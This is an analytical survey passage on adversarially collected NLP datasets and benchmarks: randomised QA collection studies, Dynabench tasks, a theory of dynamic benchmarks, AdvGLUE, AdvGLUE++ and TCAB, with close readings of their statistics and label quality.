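*Beat the AI* compared its questions with SQuAD's, which other people had written years earlier under different conditions. Any difference between the two sets could therefore come from the writers instead of the model they were trying to beat. Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* by randomly assigning 741 writers to three groups. One group tried to fool BERT, another tried to fool ELECTRA, and the third wrote ordinary questions without a model.

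All three groups saw the same 10,000 passages, each the first 100 words of a Wikipedia article, and wrote five questions per passage. Everyone earned $0.75 per passage. Writers who faced a model received another $0.15 for each question that fooled it under the same 40% rule. Each group produced about 50,000 questions. A fourth group of workers checked about a fifth of the questions, and the researchers threw out all the work of any writer who failed at least 20% of these checks.

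The design also separates trying to fool a model from succeeding, which *Beat the AI* could not do. If two of the five questions on a passage fooled BERT, Kaushik and colleagues put those two in a "fooled" training set, two picked at random from the same five in a "random" set, and two picked at random from the ordinary writers' five in an "ordinary" set. The three sets cover the same passages and are the same size, with about 11,300 training questions each for BERT and about 14,600 each for ELECTRA.

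The next table gives F1 scores for a RoBERTa model trained on the BERT sets. The last two columns are averages over 12 existing question-answering datasets, which cover subjects such as news, trivia, film plots and biomedicine. For the final column, the model was also trained on 23,100 older questions from Natural Questions.

| Training set | New questions that fooled BERT | *Beat the AI*, against RoBERTa | New ordinary questions | 12 datasets | 12 datasets, older questions added |
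|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fooled | 71.2 | 32.2 | 84.8 | 51.0 | 55.8 |
| Random | 69.8 | 31.6 | 87.8 | 55.6 | 60.3 |
| Ordinary | 65.3 | 23.4 | 88.9 | 57.5 | 61.4 |

Training on adversarial questions improved results on adversarial tests, including those that other researchers had collected with other target models. On the 12 outside datasets, training on ordinary questions gave better results on average. Training on the older questions alone gave an average of 59.1, and adding the fooled set lowered it.

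The pattern was similar for the other models, though not uniform. BERT did significantly better on 9 of the 12 datasets when trained on ordinary questions than when trained on questions collected against it. Training ELECTRA on questions written to fool it did not improve its results on the *Beat the AI* tests.

Differences in the questions probably explain much of this. Writers who could see BERT's answers asked fewer questions about dates and people, apparently because BERT answered those well. Among 1,130 development questions, 148 of the ordinary ones began with "when", compared with 50 of those that fooled BERT. In samples of 100, 7 ordinary questions needed numerical reasoning, compared with 18 in the random set and 11 in the fooled set. A model trained on such data sees fewer common questions and more unusual ones.

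The random set beat the fooled set on all 12 outside datasets, although both came from the same writers. Kaushik and colleagues conclude that trying to fool a model affects the data more than succeeding does. Wrong answers may also play a part, although they did not measure this. A question with a wrong recorded answer usually counts as a success. The dataset sizes imply that writers fooled BERT with roughly 27% of their questions. If 7% of their questions were flawed, as in *Beat the AI*, and all of them counted as successes, flawed questions would make up about a quarter of the fooled set. Their share of the random set would be smaller, because that set also includes questions that BERT answered correctly.

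### Where the two studies differ

Bartolo and colleagues concluded that models trained on adversarial questions do well on ordinary ones, while Kaushik and colleagues found that they usually do worse. The actual results are closer than the conclusions. Three outside tests appear in both studies, and on these the results for RoBERTa roughly agree when BERT is the target model:

| Test | *Beat the AI*: against BERT, minus SQuAD | Randomised study: fooled, minus ordinary | Randomised study: random, minus ordinary |
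|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD | −7.7 | −4.6 | −0.8 |
| Natural Questions | +0.8 | −5.1 | +0.9 |
| DROP | +13.2 | +7.9 | +12.3 |

*Differences in F1. The studies used different versions of the tests.*

Both studies found a large gain on DROP, which is itself adversarial, and a loss on SQuAD. The randomised study's largest losses were on datasets that *Beat the AI* did not use. RoBERTa's F1 was 11.5 points lower on SearchQA, 12.4 on TriviaQA and 11.2 on NewsQA after training on the fooled set instead of the ordinary one.

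The target model matters too. The most encouraging results in *Beat the AI* came from questions written against BiDAF, a weaker model than any Kaushik and colleagues tested. Their results fit the trend Bartolo and colleagues had already observed, that questions written against stronger models are less like ordinary ones.

The two studies also used different baselines on Natural Questions. SQuAD's writers worked from different passages, so SQuAD had no special advantage there. In the randomised study, all the training questions were about passages from Natural Questions itself, which made the ordinary set a stronger baseline. The randomised study is better evidence on whether a model in the loop improves training data, because its groups differed only in the task and the bonus.

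Adversarial questions can still improve results on other kinds of questions if they are part of a larger training mixture. *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021) describes a question-writing program trained on AdversarialQA and 10,000 SQuAD questions, which then produced a much larger set. Adding these generated questions to the human-written data raised F1 on AdversarialQA by 3.7 points and improved results on 9 of the 12 datasets from the randomised study. People trying to fool the resulting model succeeded 8.8% of the time, compared with 17.6% for the best model trained without the generated questions. But a model trained on generated questions alone scored 21.2 points lower on the BERT test than one trained on human-written adversarial questions.

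Researchers still train models on AdversarialQA. *Dynamic Chunking and Selection for Reading Comprehension of Ultra-Long Context* (2025) used it to train a classifier that helps language models read very long texts. AdversarialQA also became the first round of the question-answering test on Dynabench, the platform for adding new rounds. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that Llama 3 models scored substantially lower on adversarial questions, from Dynabench and from Jia and Liang's attack, than on ordinary SQuAD.

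## Dynabench: a platform for collecting new examples as models improve

ANLI had three planned rounds of collection, and AdversarialQA had one. Facebook AI released Dynabench in 2020 to continue this kind of collection, with a new round each time models catch up. It is an open-source website where people write examples to try to fool live models on several tasks.

### What the site added

Writers work in a browser, and the procedure is much like ANLI's. The model answers immediately, and other people check the example later. According to Kiela and colleagues, a writer can also click "inspect model" to see how much each word contributed to the answer. Writers can explain why their label is correct and, separately, why they think the model failed. Volunteers can write examples on the site, and a research team can connect the system to Mechanical Turk and pay workers.

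Dynabench opened with four tasks:

| Task | Verified model error rate | Examples | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 43.9% | 41,255 | 4 |
| Sentiment | 35.0% | 19,975 | 3 |
| Question answering | 33.7% | 36,406 | 2 |
| NLI | 33.2% | 170,294 | 4 |

Kiela and colleagues cite these error rates as proof that language processing was far from solved, but the rates are hard to reconcile with the projects' own reports. ANLI's rate was 18% in its first round and 8–9% in the next two, so four rounds could not average 33%. The total is only about 1,000 examples higher than that of ANLI's first three rounds, and the 33% probably describes only the new examples. The question-answering total is likewise only 406 examples higher than AdversarialQA's. The sentiment and hate speech projects report rates of about 19% and 36.6%.

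At first, adding another task took months of programming. *Dynatask* (Thrush, Tirumala and colleagues, 2022) replaced most of this work with a short configuration file that a researcher can write in minutes. For NLI, the researcher specifies two pieces of text as the input and one of three labels as the output. The system then generates the pages for writing and checking examples, along with a leaderboard. The researcher also chooses how to decide whether the model was wrong, such as by exact match, by a word-overlap threshold like the one in *Beat the AI*, or by asking the writer. An administrator must approve each new task, and its owner has to find and pay the writers.

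Facebook AI's *Dynaboard* (2021) introduced a second addition, hosted evaluation. Developers upload their models instead of the models' answers, and the site runs them on all of a task's datasets. It measures accuracy, speed, memory use, fairness and robustness, and combines them into one score with weights that users can change. On the question-answering leaderboard that Thrush and colleagues show, an ELECTRA model had the highest F1, 82.7, but processed 2.3 examples a second, while RoBERTa scored 69.7 and processed 6.9. An uploaded model can also become a target model in the next round.

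### Sentiment: editing real reviews

The sentiment dataset, *DynaSent* (Potts, Wu and colleagues, 2020), combines sentences that researchers found with sentences that people wrote to fool a model. Its three labels are positive, negative and neutral.

In round 1, the researchers ran a RoBERTa model on existing sentences from Yelp reviews instead of asking people to write new ones. Half of their sample consisted of sentences the model had probably mislabelled, because it called them positive in one-star reviews or negative in five-star reviews. A negative review can contain a positive sentence, so five crowd workers labelled each sentence in the sample. For 47% of the sentences, most workers agreed on one of the three sentiment labels and the model had chosen another. For example, the model called "I was very mistaken, it was much more!" negative, while four of the five workers called it positive.

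For round 2, the researchers added these sentences to the training data, trained a new model and put it on Dynabench. Some workers tried to fool it with sentences written from scratch, while others received a sentence from a real review to edit.

In small trials, the edited sentences were longer and used a wider vocabulary, which made them more like the real sentences from round 1. Workers who wrote from scratch fell into habits, and dozens of their sentences reported someone else's opinion and then denied it, as in "They said it would be great, but they were wrong". A model trained on many of these could learn the formula without getting better at judging sentiment. The researchers therefore switched entirely to editing and used the earlier sentences only for training. However, length and vocabulary are indirect measures of quality, and sentences edited from Yelp reviews probably still sound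 like reviews.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Source | sentences found in reviews | sentences written on Dynabench |
| Training sentences | 94,459 | 18,535 |
| Test sentences | 3,600 | 720 |
| Sentences that fooled the target model | 47% | about 19% |
| Round 1 target model's score | 33.3 | 56.8 |
| Round 2 target model's score | 81.4 | 33.3 |
| Human score | 88.0 | 90.0 |

*Scores are macro-F1 on the test sentences. Each round also has a development set of the same size as its test set.*

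The drop from 47% to 19% does not measure how much the model improved, because in round 1 the researchers picked sentences that it was likely to get wrong. Many attempts in round 2 also did not count, because workers often wrote sentences that were partly favourable and partly not. The people checking these sentences labelled them "mixed", a label the model could not give. Mixed sentences made up 18% of the training data in round 2, up from 4% in round 1.

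The test sets contain only sentences on which at least four of five workers agreed. Potts and colleagues chose these sentences so that the target model would score 33.3, the same as guessing. A new round is due once a model reaches the human score. That score is a deliberately cautious estimate, since almost half the workers who labelled the round 1 test and development sentences never disagreed with the majority.

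Potts and colleagues also used the five-person check to relabel development sentences from SST, an older standard benchmark of film-review sentences. A majority of workers chose "neutral" for only 44 of the 229 sentences that SST labels neutral. Workers judged most of the others favourable, unfavourable or mixed, so a model marked wrong on SST's neutral sentences may often be right.

### Hate speech: trained writers instead of a crowd

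For hate speech, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) hired 20 people for *Learning from the Worst*, trained them extensively and paid them £16 an hour over four months. The work required detailed guidelines on what counts as hate, and a small team was easier to support while its members read and wrote abuse.

The first target model was a RoBERTa trained on about 469,000 entries from 11 public datasets. After each round, the researchers added the new entries to the training data and retrained the model. Writers used their own ideas in round 1 and a list of known weaknesses in round 2. In round 3, they took inspiration from real hateful posts, which they had to change substantially. In round 4, each writer did the same for one assigned group, such as Muslims or women.

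From round 2 on, half the entries were perturbations, in which a writer changed an existing entry as little as possible to reverse its label, for instance by redirecting an attack from a minority to the local council. A model that relies only on the angry wording will get one of the two versions wrong.

| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entries | 11,157 | 9,996 | 9,950 | 10,152 |
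| Entries that fooled the target model | 54.7% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 27.7% |
| Agreement between checkers (alpha) | – | 0.815 | 0.55 | 0.52 |
| Target model's macro-F1 on the round's test set | 44.8 | 66.1 | 77.0 | 76.0 |

The fall in the error rate after round 1 exaggerates the model's improvement. The overall rate of 36.6% covers all 41,255 entries, including the perturbations, which people wrote without seeing the model's answers. But Vidgen and colleagues note that the writers grew more skilled, which would hide some of the improvement in later rounds.

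Agreement among the people who checked the entries also fell sharply, as measured by Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Later rounds contained more subtle and indirect abuse, on which people disagree more. Experts reviewed the disputed entries (967 of them in round 4), but a model marked wrong on such an entry may have given a label that a reasonable person would also choose.

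A model trained only on the roughly 8,000 entries from round 2 scored 74.9 on the round 4 test, while the first target model, trained on 469,000 public entries, scored 60.9. Part of the gap probably comes from the definition of hate, which was the same in rounds 2 and 4 but varied among the public datasets. Adding the round 3 data to the target model's training data raised its score on the round 4 test only from 74.8 to 76.0.

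The models also improved on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test items that other researchers built in the style of CheckList. The first target model got 60% right and the last 95%. This test was not fully independent, because the list of weaknesses that writers used in round 2 included many of those that HateCheck tests.

Vidgen and colleagues did not compare their team with crowd workers, so the benefit of training the writers is uncertain. The team's small size was also a drawback. Some writers reused one sentence pattern and changed only the group it named, until the researchers banned this. A model's score also dropped substantially on entries by writers whose work it had not seen in training, so the researchers took about half of each test set from such writers.

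### Objections and replies

Kiela and colleagues accept that examples written to fool a model may drift away from natural language, because crowd workers are not typical speakers and are not trying to communicate anything. One response is to have people edit real sentences, which the sentiment trials support. Another is to train on a mix of adversarial and ordinary examples, but the evidence for this conflicts. In *Beat the AI*, mixing preserved RoBERTa's SQuAD score. In the later randomised study, supplementing older, ordinary questions with ones that had fooled BERT lowered average scores on outside datasets.

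A related concern is that test sets built by searching for failures leave out easier cases that a good test also needs. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) credits this concern to Samuel Bowman and George Dahl. Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on ordinary data too, which takes little extra effort and deals with the problem.

Bowman and Dahl, and later Jason Phang and colleagues, also questioned whether such tests are fair to the model they target. The sentiment scores show how serious this bias can be. On the round 2 test, the newer model scored 33.3 and the older one 56.8, because the researchers had selected sentences that the newer model found hard. On round 1, the newer model scored 81.4 and the older one 33.3. A ranking based on only one of these rounds would therefore depend on which model the round had targeted.

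Kiela and colleagues propose using several target models with different designs, and they started a fourth NLI round with two models. They note that ANLI's results did not differ dramatically between models, but they give no evidence that using a mix of models removes the bias. They also concede that the mix cannot include future models.

The hate speech dataset suggests a simpler remedy. Its test sets are drawn from all the entries, including those the target model got right. On each test from rounds 2, 3 and 4, that round's target model scored higher than every earlier target model. The bias therefore seems to come mainly from keeping only failures, or from choosing items to give the target model a low score. However, including entries the model got right makes a test easier, so scores will reach their ceiling sooner.

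A changing benchmark also makes scores from different years difficult to compare. Kiela and colleagues answer that machine translation researchers have long coped with a new test set every year. This is only an analogy, but hosted evaluation offers a practical solution because the site can run every model on every round. The hate speech results show why it matters to test on both old and new rounds. The second target model had more training data than the first and did far better on the round 1 test, but it scored lower on the round 3 test, 62.9 compared with 66.1.

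The last objection is that collection never ends and grows more expensive as models become harder to fool. Kiela and colleagues reply that a longer-lasting test may be worth the expense, but they call this a bet. ANLI gives them some support, because models tested on it in 2026 still made many mistakes. But nobody has shown that an ordinary test set that cost the same would not have lasted as long.

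### Why progress can stall

If collection continued indefinitely, would it eventually produce a model without errors? Shirali and colleagues studied this question mathematically. They start with data *D*₀ from ordinary collection and assume that some perfect model exists. Each round *t* then has three steps:

1. Developers train a model *h*ₜ that is wrong on at most a small share ε of the current data *D*ₜ.
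2. Writers find the inputs on which *h*ₜ is wrong. Call this collection of errors *E*ₜ.
3. The organisers mix the errors from all the rounds so far with the original data:

*D*ₜ₊₁ = mix(*D*₀, *E*₀, *E*₁, …, *E*ₜ)

The final answer to any input is a majority vote of all the models. If developers could always reach zero error on the current data, three rounds would be enough to make the vote correct on every input, because no model would repeat an earlier model's mistake and at most one of the three could be wrong about any input.

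Real models make some errors even on the data used to train them. Suppose ε is 1% and *D*₀ represents all the inputs that matter. The first model is wrong on at most 1% of inputs. Half of the next round's data consists of those errors, so the second model can get at most 2% of them wrong without exceeding its limit of 1% overall. Both models are wrong on at most 2% of 1%, or 0.02% of all inputs. The same reasoning gives 0.03% for the first and third models and 0.06% for the second and third. A majority vote of the three models fails only when at least two are wrong, which happens on at most 0.11% of inputs. In general, the error after three rounds is at most a constant times ε².

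Further rounds do not improve this guarantee. Shirali and colleagues prove that in some cases the error stays above ε²/8, no matter how many rounds follow or how the organisers weight the data and the votes. The error persists because a model can forget much of what it learned in an earlier round and still meet its target. After 20 rounds, for example, an equal mix of the data has 21 parts, so a model that may be wrong on 1% of the whole can be wrong on 21% of any one part if all its errors fall there.

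The proof shows only that progress can stall. To see how often it might, the researchers simulated the process 100 times with a set of labelled photographs and 50 times with SNLI. They kept only items that one model had already labelled correctly, so a perfect score was possible. In both cases, the average error of the vote levelled off above zero. With the photographs, most runs that started badly stayed bad. These simulations used small models and reweighted existing items, while real writers can invent new ones. By the end of the 20-round NLI experiment by Wallace and colleagues, data written against an updated model was more useful than ordinary data. But that experiment tested single models that were still far from perfect, so it is weak evidence of where progress would stop.

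Unreliable labels cause a more immediate problem. Suppose a task has two labels, 5% of inputs are labeled at random, and a model is wrong on another 1% of inputs. The model will disagree with about half of the random labels, or 2.5% of inputs, so it will appear to be wrong on 3.5% of inputs, and about 71% of those apparent errors will be noise. Writers who collect these errors fill much of the next round with inputs that have no right answer. Shirali and colleagues prove that such inputs can come to make up a substantial share of the data. Having other people check the examples removes plain mistakes, but it helps less when people disagree about the right label, as they did for many of the hate speech entries.

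Shirali and colleagues also analysed a more complex design with two levels. The organisers run three rounds as before and combine the three models into one by majority vote. Writers then look for errors in the combined model, and those errors go into the starting data for another three rounds. After a third set of three rounds, the three combined models vote. This lowers the guaranteed error from order ε² to order ε³. If ε is 1% and constants are ignored, it falls from one error in 10,000 inputs to one in a million.

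The gain requires nine rounds of collection instead of three. The rounds have to run one after another, because separate teams working at the same time might find the same errors. A third level would take 27 rounds, more than any project the researchers knew of had completed. The theory also assumes that writers find a perfectly representative sample of each model's errors. Real writers will do worse, so the theory is stronger evidence for the limits than for the gains.

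### What became of the platform

By 2022, Dynabench had hosted 24 tasks and 38 rounds of collection and gathered 559,229 examples, and 5,595 crowd workers had taken part. Facebook AI then handed it to MLCommons, an engineering consortium known for its tests of computer hardware. MLCommons later merged the Dynabench group with DataPerf, a series of contests on dataset quality.

Several later projects used the site for purposes other than fooling a model. The 2023 BabyLM contest, for language models trained on small amounts of text, took all its entries through Dynabench leaderboards, according to *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025). *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) used a Dynabench interface in November and December 2023 to record 8,011 conversations between people and 21 language models. The 1,500 participants, born in 75 countries, rated the answers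 by personal preference, so there was no correct label to check. *Adversarial Nibbler* (2024) came closest to the original idea, with a public contest to find innocent-looking prompts that lead image generators to produce unsafe pictures. None of these projects added a round to the four original tasks.

The platform also supported a medical study, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, February 2026), which tested whether chatbots helped 1,298 people identify a medical condition and decide what to do about it. The funding note in Scimex's *Medical decision-making not improved by AI chatbots* lists MLCommons' support for the Dynabench platform. The chatbots included GPT-4o and Llama 3, both released in 2024, so the study is weak evidence that anyone was collecting data on the site in 2026.

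MLCommons was still updating the platform's code in July 2025. Its *Data-centric ML* page lists plans that include adding three new tasks a year, better supporting experiments with large language models, and finding sustainable funding. The page also says the group's main research question is whether collecting data with people and models in the loop leads to faster progress. Kiela and colleagues founded the platform on the hypothesis that it does.

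## Adversarial GLUE: automatic attacks checked by people

On Dynabench, people both write and check the examples, but programs can do the writing and leave only the checking to people. In *Adversarial GLUE*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021) ran automatic attacks on five of GLUE's tasks and kept only the altered texts to which a panel of crowd workers still gave the original label. They then added examples from older datasets. The resulting benchmark, AdvGLUE, has 4,978 test items.

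In SST-2, a model judges whether a sentence from a film review is favourable. MNLI (GLUE's name for MultiNLI) and RTE are NLI tasks, though RTE has only two labels, "entailment" and "not entailment". In QNLI, the model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in QQP, it judges whether two questions from the website Quora mean the same thing.

### Fourteen sources of examples

The paper counts 14 attack methods, but only eight of them produced texts for the panel to check.

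| Group | Sources | Test items | Checked by the panel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word changes | TextFooler, TextBugger, BERT-ATTACK, SememePSO, CompAttack | 2,546 | yes |
| Rewritten sentences | SCPN, T3, AdvFever | 672 | yes |
| Distractions | StressTest, CheckList | 1,013 | no |
| "Human-crafted" | ANLI, CheckList, StressTest, AdvSQuAD | 747 | no |

Four of the five word-level attacks also appear in TextAttack. The fifth, CompAttack, combines the kinds of changes the others make and needs access to the target model's parameters.

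The sentence-level attacks change a sentence's structure. SCPN paraphrases a sentence to fit a chosen grammatical pattern, and T3 alters the vector representing a whole sentence, then turns it back into words. AdvFever applies 23 fixed rules. One rule turned "I'll bet the video game is a lot more fun than the film" into a sentence beginning "There exists a lot more fun than the film that goes by".

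The distractions are additions that should not affect the answer, such as a random web link or the words "and true is true". Wang and colleagues treated these as valid by definition. They also relied on the original checks for the "human-crafted" items, which come from existing datasets and templates. As a result, the panel never saw 1,760 of the test items, or 35%.

### From a successful attack to a test item

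The attacks started from GLUE's development examples, using 1,000 from each of the larger sets and all of those for SST-2 and RTE. Each attack targeted one of three models: a BERT, a RoBERTa and an ensemble of RoBERTas. Successful examples then had to pass several checks.

Each adversarial example first had to transfer, which meant fooling the other two target models as well. Next, a program discarded any word-level example in which the attack had changed more than 15% of the words. No sentence of six words or fewer could pass, since changing one word in six is already about 17%. For rewritten sentences, the program kept those that scored as most similar to the originals.

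Five workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk then labelled each remaining example. To qualify, a worker had to label at least 85% of 20 ordinary examples correctly. Of the 100 people who tried each task, 70 qualified for SST-2 and 33 for MNLI. An example entered the benchmark if at least four of the five workers gave it its original label.

Suppose a target model labels *N* source texts correctly, an attack fools it on *S* of them (an attack success rate of *S*/*N*), and *K* of those successes pass every check. Then

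curated success rate = *K* / *N*

filter rate = 1 − (curated success rate / attack success rate) = 1 − *K* / *S*

On SST-2, TextFooler had an attack success rate of 95.38% and a curated success rate of 8.97%, averaged over the three target models. Its filter rate was therefore 1 − 8.97/95.38, or about 91%. For all eight attacks and all five tasks, the curated success rate was below 11%.

### What the 90% figure measures

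According to the paper's abstract, around 90% of the adversarial examples either changed the original meaning or misled the human judges too. The figures in its appendix are different. The table shows the results of the checks for every 100 successful word-level attacks, averaged over the five attack methods.

| | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attacks | 100 | 100 |
| Did not fool the other two models | −61.54 | −41.36 |
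| Changed more than 15% of the words | −16.01 | −39.39 |
| **Reached the human judges** | **22.45** | **19.25** |
| Fewer than four judges agreed | −8.07 | −8.64 |
| Judges agreed on a different label | −3.93 | −4.97 |
| **Kept** | **10.45** | **5.64** |

About 86% of the discarded examples were removed before anyone read them. The most common reason was failure to transfer between models, which is unrelated to validity. An example that fools BERT but not RoBERTa can be valid, though it is less useful in a benchmark for many models. The limit on changed words is also only a rough guide to validity, because it treats a harmless typo and an antonym as equally large changes.

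The 90% is therefore the share that did not qualify for this benchmark. The share that people found invalid or unclear comes from the examples they actually read:

- SST-2: (8.07 + 3.93) / 22.45 = 53%
- MNLI: (8.64 + 4.97) / 19.25 = 71%

The other three tasks fall between these two. Rejection rates this high still support the paper's main practical point, that automatic attacks need human checking. But they don't show how many of the unread examples were valid, so on SST-2 the invalid or unclear share of all successful attacks could in principle be anywhere from 12% to 90%.

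The examples that reached the judges were not typical either. If an attack changes "wonderful" to "terrible", all three target models will probably change their answer, and correctly. The transfer filter therefore tends to keep examples whose correct label has changed. The word limit may counteract this by removing the most heavily altered texts.

TextFooler's results suggest that the transfer filter lowers the share of examples that pass human review. In the earlier survey of altered reviews, people gave 85.9% of TextFooler's texts the recorded label. At that rate, about 85% of its examples should pass a panel that needs four votes out of five, if the judges' errors are independent. On SST-2, only 37% of the TextFooler examples shown to the panel passed. The source texts and judges also differed, so the filter may not explain the whole gap.

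Some of the rejections would have happened without any attack. When Wang and colleagues tested their qualified workers on 100 ordinary examples per task, individual workers were right 89.2% of the time on SST-2 and 80.4% on MNLI. If a worker is right with probability *p*, and errors are again independent, an ordinary example passes the panel with probability

*p*⁵ + 5*p*⁴(1 − *p*)

This comes to 91% for SST-2 and 75% for MNLI, so the panel would reject roughly 9% and 25% of unaltered examples. In practice, errors cluster on ambiguous items, which probably makes the true figures somewhat lower. The attacks still cause most of the rejections, but MNLI's 71% rejection rate overstates their effect.

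The average also hides a large difference between typos and word swaps. These are the shares of each attack's examples that the judges rejected, out of those they saw:

| Attack | SST-2 | MNLI |
|---|---|---|
| TextBugger (mostly typos) | 22% | 35% |
| CompAttack | 50% | 83% |
| BERT-ATTACK | 52% | 80% |
| TextFooler | 63% | 78% |
| SememePSO | 65% | 77% |

On MNLI, the rejection rate for TextBugger, which introduces typos, is not far above the 25% estimated for ordinary examples. People can read "hu ge" as "huge", but when a word is wrong they have to guess what the writer meant. Typos are the largest group of word-level test items (933 of 2,546), mainly because so many of them passed human review.

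### How reliable are the examples that passed?

A few doubtful items passed the human check. One of the paper's examples is a pair of Quora questions, labeled "not equivalent", about whether a person can learn MMA (mixed martial arts) at 26 and at 24. An attack rewrote the first question as "You can learn MMA at 24?", and the target models changed their answer to "equivalent". That now looks like the right answer, since both questions are about learning MMA at 24, but the benchmark counts it as a mistake.

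Wang and colleagues estimate human accuracy on the checked examples at 85–92%, depending on the task, by comparing one randomly picked judge with the majority of the five. But they kept only examples on which at least four of the five judges agreed, so a random judge should match the majority at least 80% of the time. This selection raises the human estimate without raising model scores in the same way, so the two can't be compared directly.

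### The 2021 results

All the models did much worse on AdvGLUE than on ordinary GLUE examples from the same five tasks.

| Model | GLUE | AdvGLUE |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 85.76 | 33.68 |
| ELECTRA | 93.16 | 41.69 |
| RoBERTa | 91.44 | 50.21 |
| T5 | 90.39 | 56.82 |
| ALBERT | 91.87 | 59.22 |
| DeBERTa | 92.67 | 60.86 |

*Average scores over the five tasks. Each model is the version called "Large", except ALBERT, which is the "XXLarge" version.*

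Random guessing would score roughly 45%, so BERT and ELECTRA did worse than chance and RoBERTa only slightly better. Special training helped little. SMART, which trains a model to give stable answers when its input changes slightly, raised RoBERTa's score to 53.71 but lowered BERT's to 30.29.

The table shows results for fresh copies of BERT and RoBERTa. The copies that the attacks targeted would score zero, because the filter kept only examples they got wrong. As with the retrained models in *Beat the AI*, a fresh copy does much better. RoBERTa got 50–60% of the word-level items right, although random guessing also scores higher here than in *Beat the AI*.

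AdvGLUE may be unfair to BERT and RoBERTa, because it was built to fool them. Wang and colleagues argue that the transfer filter solves this problem, and they point to ELECTRA, which no attack had targeted and which still scored below RoBERTa. But ELECTRA's deficit comes mostly from MNLI and RTE, where it scored about 17% and 23%, far below chance. It matched RoBERTa on SST-2. ALBERT and T5 were no better than RoBERTa on GLUE, or barely so, but beat it on AdvGLUE by 9 and 7 points. An unfair test would produce that pattern, so it remains unclear whether the benchmark is fair.

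### Were the human-written examples the hardest?

Wang and colleagues report that models were most vulnerable to human-crafted examples. This is the closest AdvGLUE comes to comparing people with programs, but the breakdown by source makes it harder to conclude that people write stronger attacks. The last column comes from *DecodingTrust* (2023), a broad study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 that ran both models on the AdvGLUE test set.

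| Source of examples | Average of the six 2021 models | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-ATTACK | 60.0% | 76.3% |
| TextBugger | 57.4% | 90.6% |
| SememePSO | 56.3% | 79.1% |
| TextFooler | 55.6% | 75.1% |
| CompAttack (listed as SemAttack in later work) | 52.9% | 79.8% |
| Rewritten sentences | 51.8% | 70.8% |
| Distractions | 39.7% | 64.8% |
| AdvSQuAD* | 41.5% | 100% |
| CheckList templates* | 41.0% | 87.7% |
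| StressTest number problems* | 32.1% | 70.6% |
| ANLI* | 20.6% | 63.2% |

*Accuracy. An asterisk marks the sources that the paper groups as "human-crafted".*

Programs generated most of the 747 "human-crafted" items. CheckList, which fills in templates, and StressTest, which builds its number problems by rule, supply 497 of them. AdvSQuAD consists of Jia and Liang's distracting sentences, which a program drafted and crowd workers corrected. Only the 193 items from ANLI, under 4% of the test set, were written freely by people trying to fool a model.

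Those 193 items were by far the hardest for the 2021 models, but they differ from the word-level items in more than who wrote them. A word-level attack starts from a GLUE example that the model answered correctly and may change only a few words, while an ANLI writer can choose any hypothesis, including one that needs arithmetic or outside knowledge. ANLI's examples also did not have to pass the transfer filter, meet the word limit or go through the panel.

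The tasks also differ. All the ANLI and StressTest items belong to MNLI, which has three labels, so guessing scores 33%. The word-level averages cover all five tasks, four of which have two labels. The correct label for all 57 AdvSQuAD items is that the sentence does not answer the question, so a model that always gave that label would match GPT-4's perfect score.

*DecodingTrust* concludes that for GPT-4 the human-crafted examples were about as hard as the word-level ones and easier than the sentence-level ones. But the average for human-crafted examples gives AdvSQuAD's 57 items the same weight as ANLI's 193. Taken alone, ANLI was among the three hardest of the 14 sources, close behind SCPN's paraphrases and StressTest's repeated "and true is true". The sentences that people wrote in 2019 to fool models were therefore harder for GPT-4 than the word swaps, but only about as hard as a repeated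 meaningless phrase.

### AdvGLUE++: new target models

GPT-4's best average on AdvGLUE was 78.4%, compared with 88.3% on the corresponding unaltered examples. GPT-3.5 scored 67.4% on AdvGLUE. AdvGLUE's attacks had targeted BERT-type models, so *DecodingTrust* introduced AdvGLUE++, with examples made by five word-level attacks against Alpaca, Vicuna and StableVicuna, three chatbots of the time.

These examples lowered the scores much further. With the same prompt, GPT-4 scored 78.2% on AdvGLUE but 55.6% on the examples written to fool Alpaca, and GPT-3.5 fell from 67.4% to 49.2%. *DecodingTrust* cites these drops as evidence that both models remain vulnerable to strong attacks.

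Wrong labels may explain much of the drop, because the description of how AdvGLUE++ was made includes no panel of human judges. The results for QQP, the duplicate-question task, are especially suspicious. On its Alpaca examples, GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label only 23% of the time and GPT-3.5 only 25%, although both had scored at least 85% on ordinary pairs with the same prompt. Because the task has two labels, confusing text should push a model towards 50%, but these scores are far lower, which means both models usually chose the other label.

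In a hypothetical example, an attack takes the equivalent questions "How do I lose weight?" and "How can I lose weight?" and changes "weight" to "burden" in one of them. The questions now mean different things, but the label is still "equivalent". A better model is more likely to detect the difference and lose a point for it.

### TCAB: 1.5 million attacks, mostly unchecked

In *TCAB*, Asthana, Xie and colleagues (2022) ran 12 attacks from TextAttack and a similar library against BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, and collected 1,504,607 successful adversarial examples from six datasets. Three of the datasets contain reviews or tweets labelled for sentiment, and three contain comments labelled for abuse.

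Unlike AdvGLUE, the dataset is meant for training classifiers to recognise attacks, which a website might use against spammers with off-the-shelf software. An altered text is useful for this even if its correct label has changed. Asthana and colleagues' classifiers distinguished altered texts from clean ones with an average accuracy of 91.7%, and identified the attack correctly 66.7% of the time.

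TCAB's labels are its weak point as a robustness test. Five workers rated each of 5,581 examples, under 0.4% of the total, and the median rating matched the original label for 67.6% of them. The share was about 81% for the abuse datasets but only 48–52% for the sentiment ones. In one attack counted as a success, "the acting is amateurish" became "the acting is enthusiastic" and the classifier's answer changed to "positive". Abusive comments probably keep their label more often because they tend to contain several offensive words, and misspelling one leaves the rest.

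If the sample is representative, around a million of TCAB's 1.5 million examples (68%) are usable, but nobody knows which ones. Finding them would take some 7.5 million judgements at five per text, which is why AdvGLUE has thousands of items while TCAB has over a million.

### Where newer models stand

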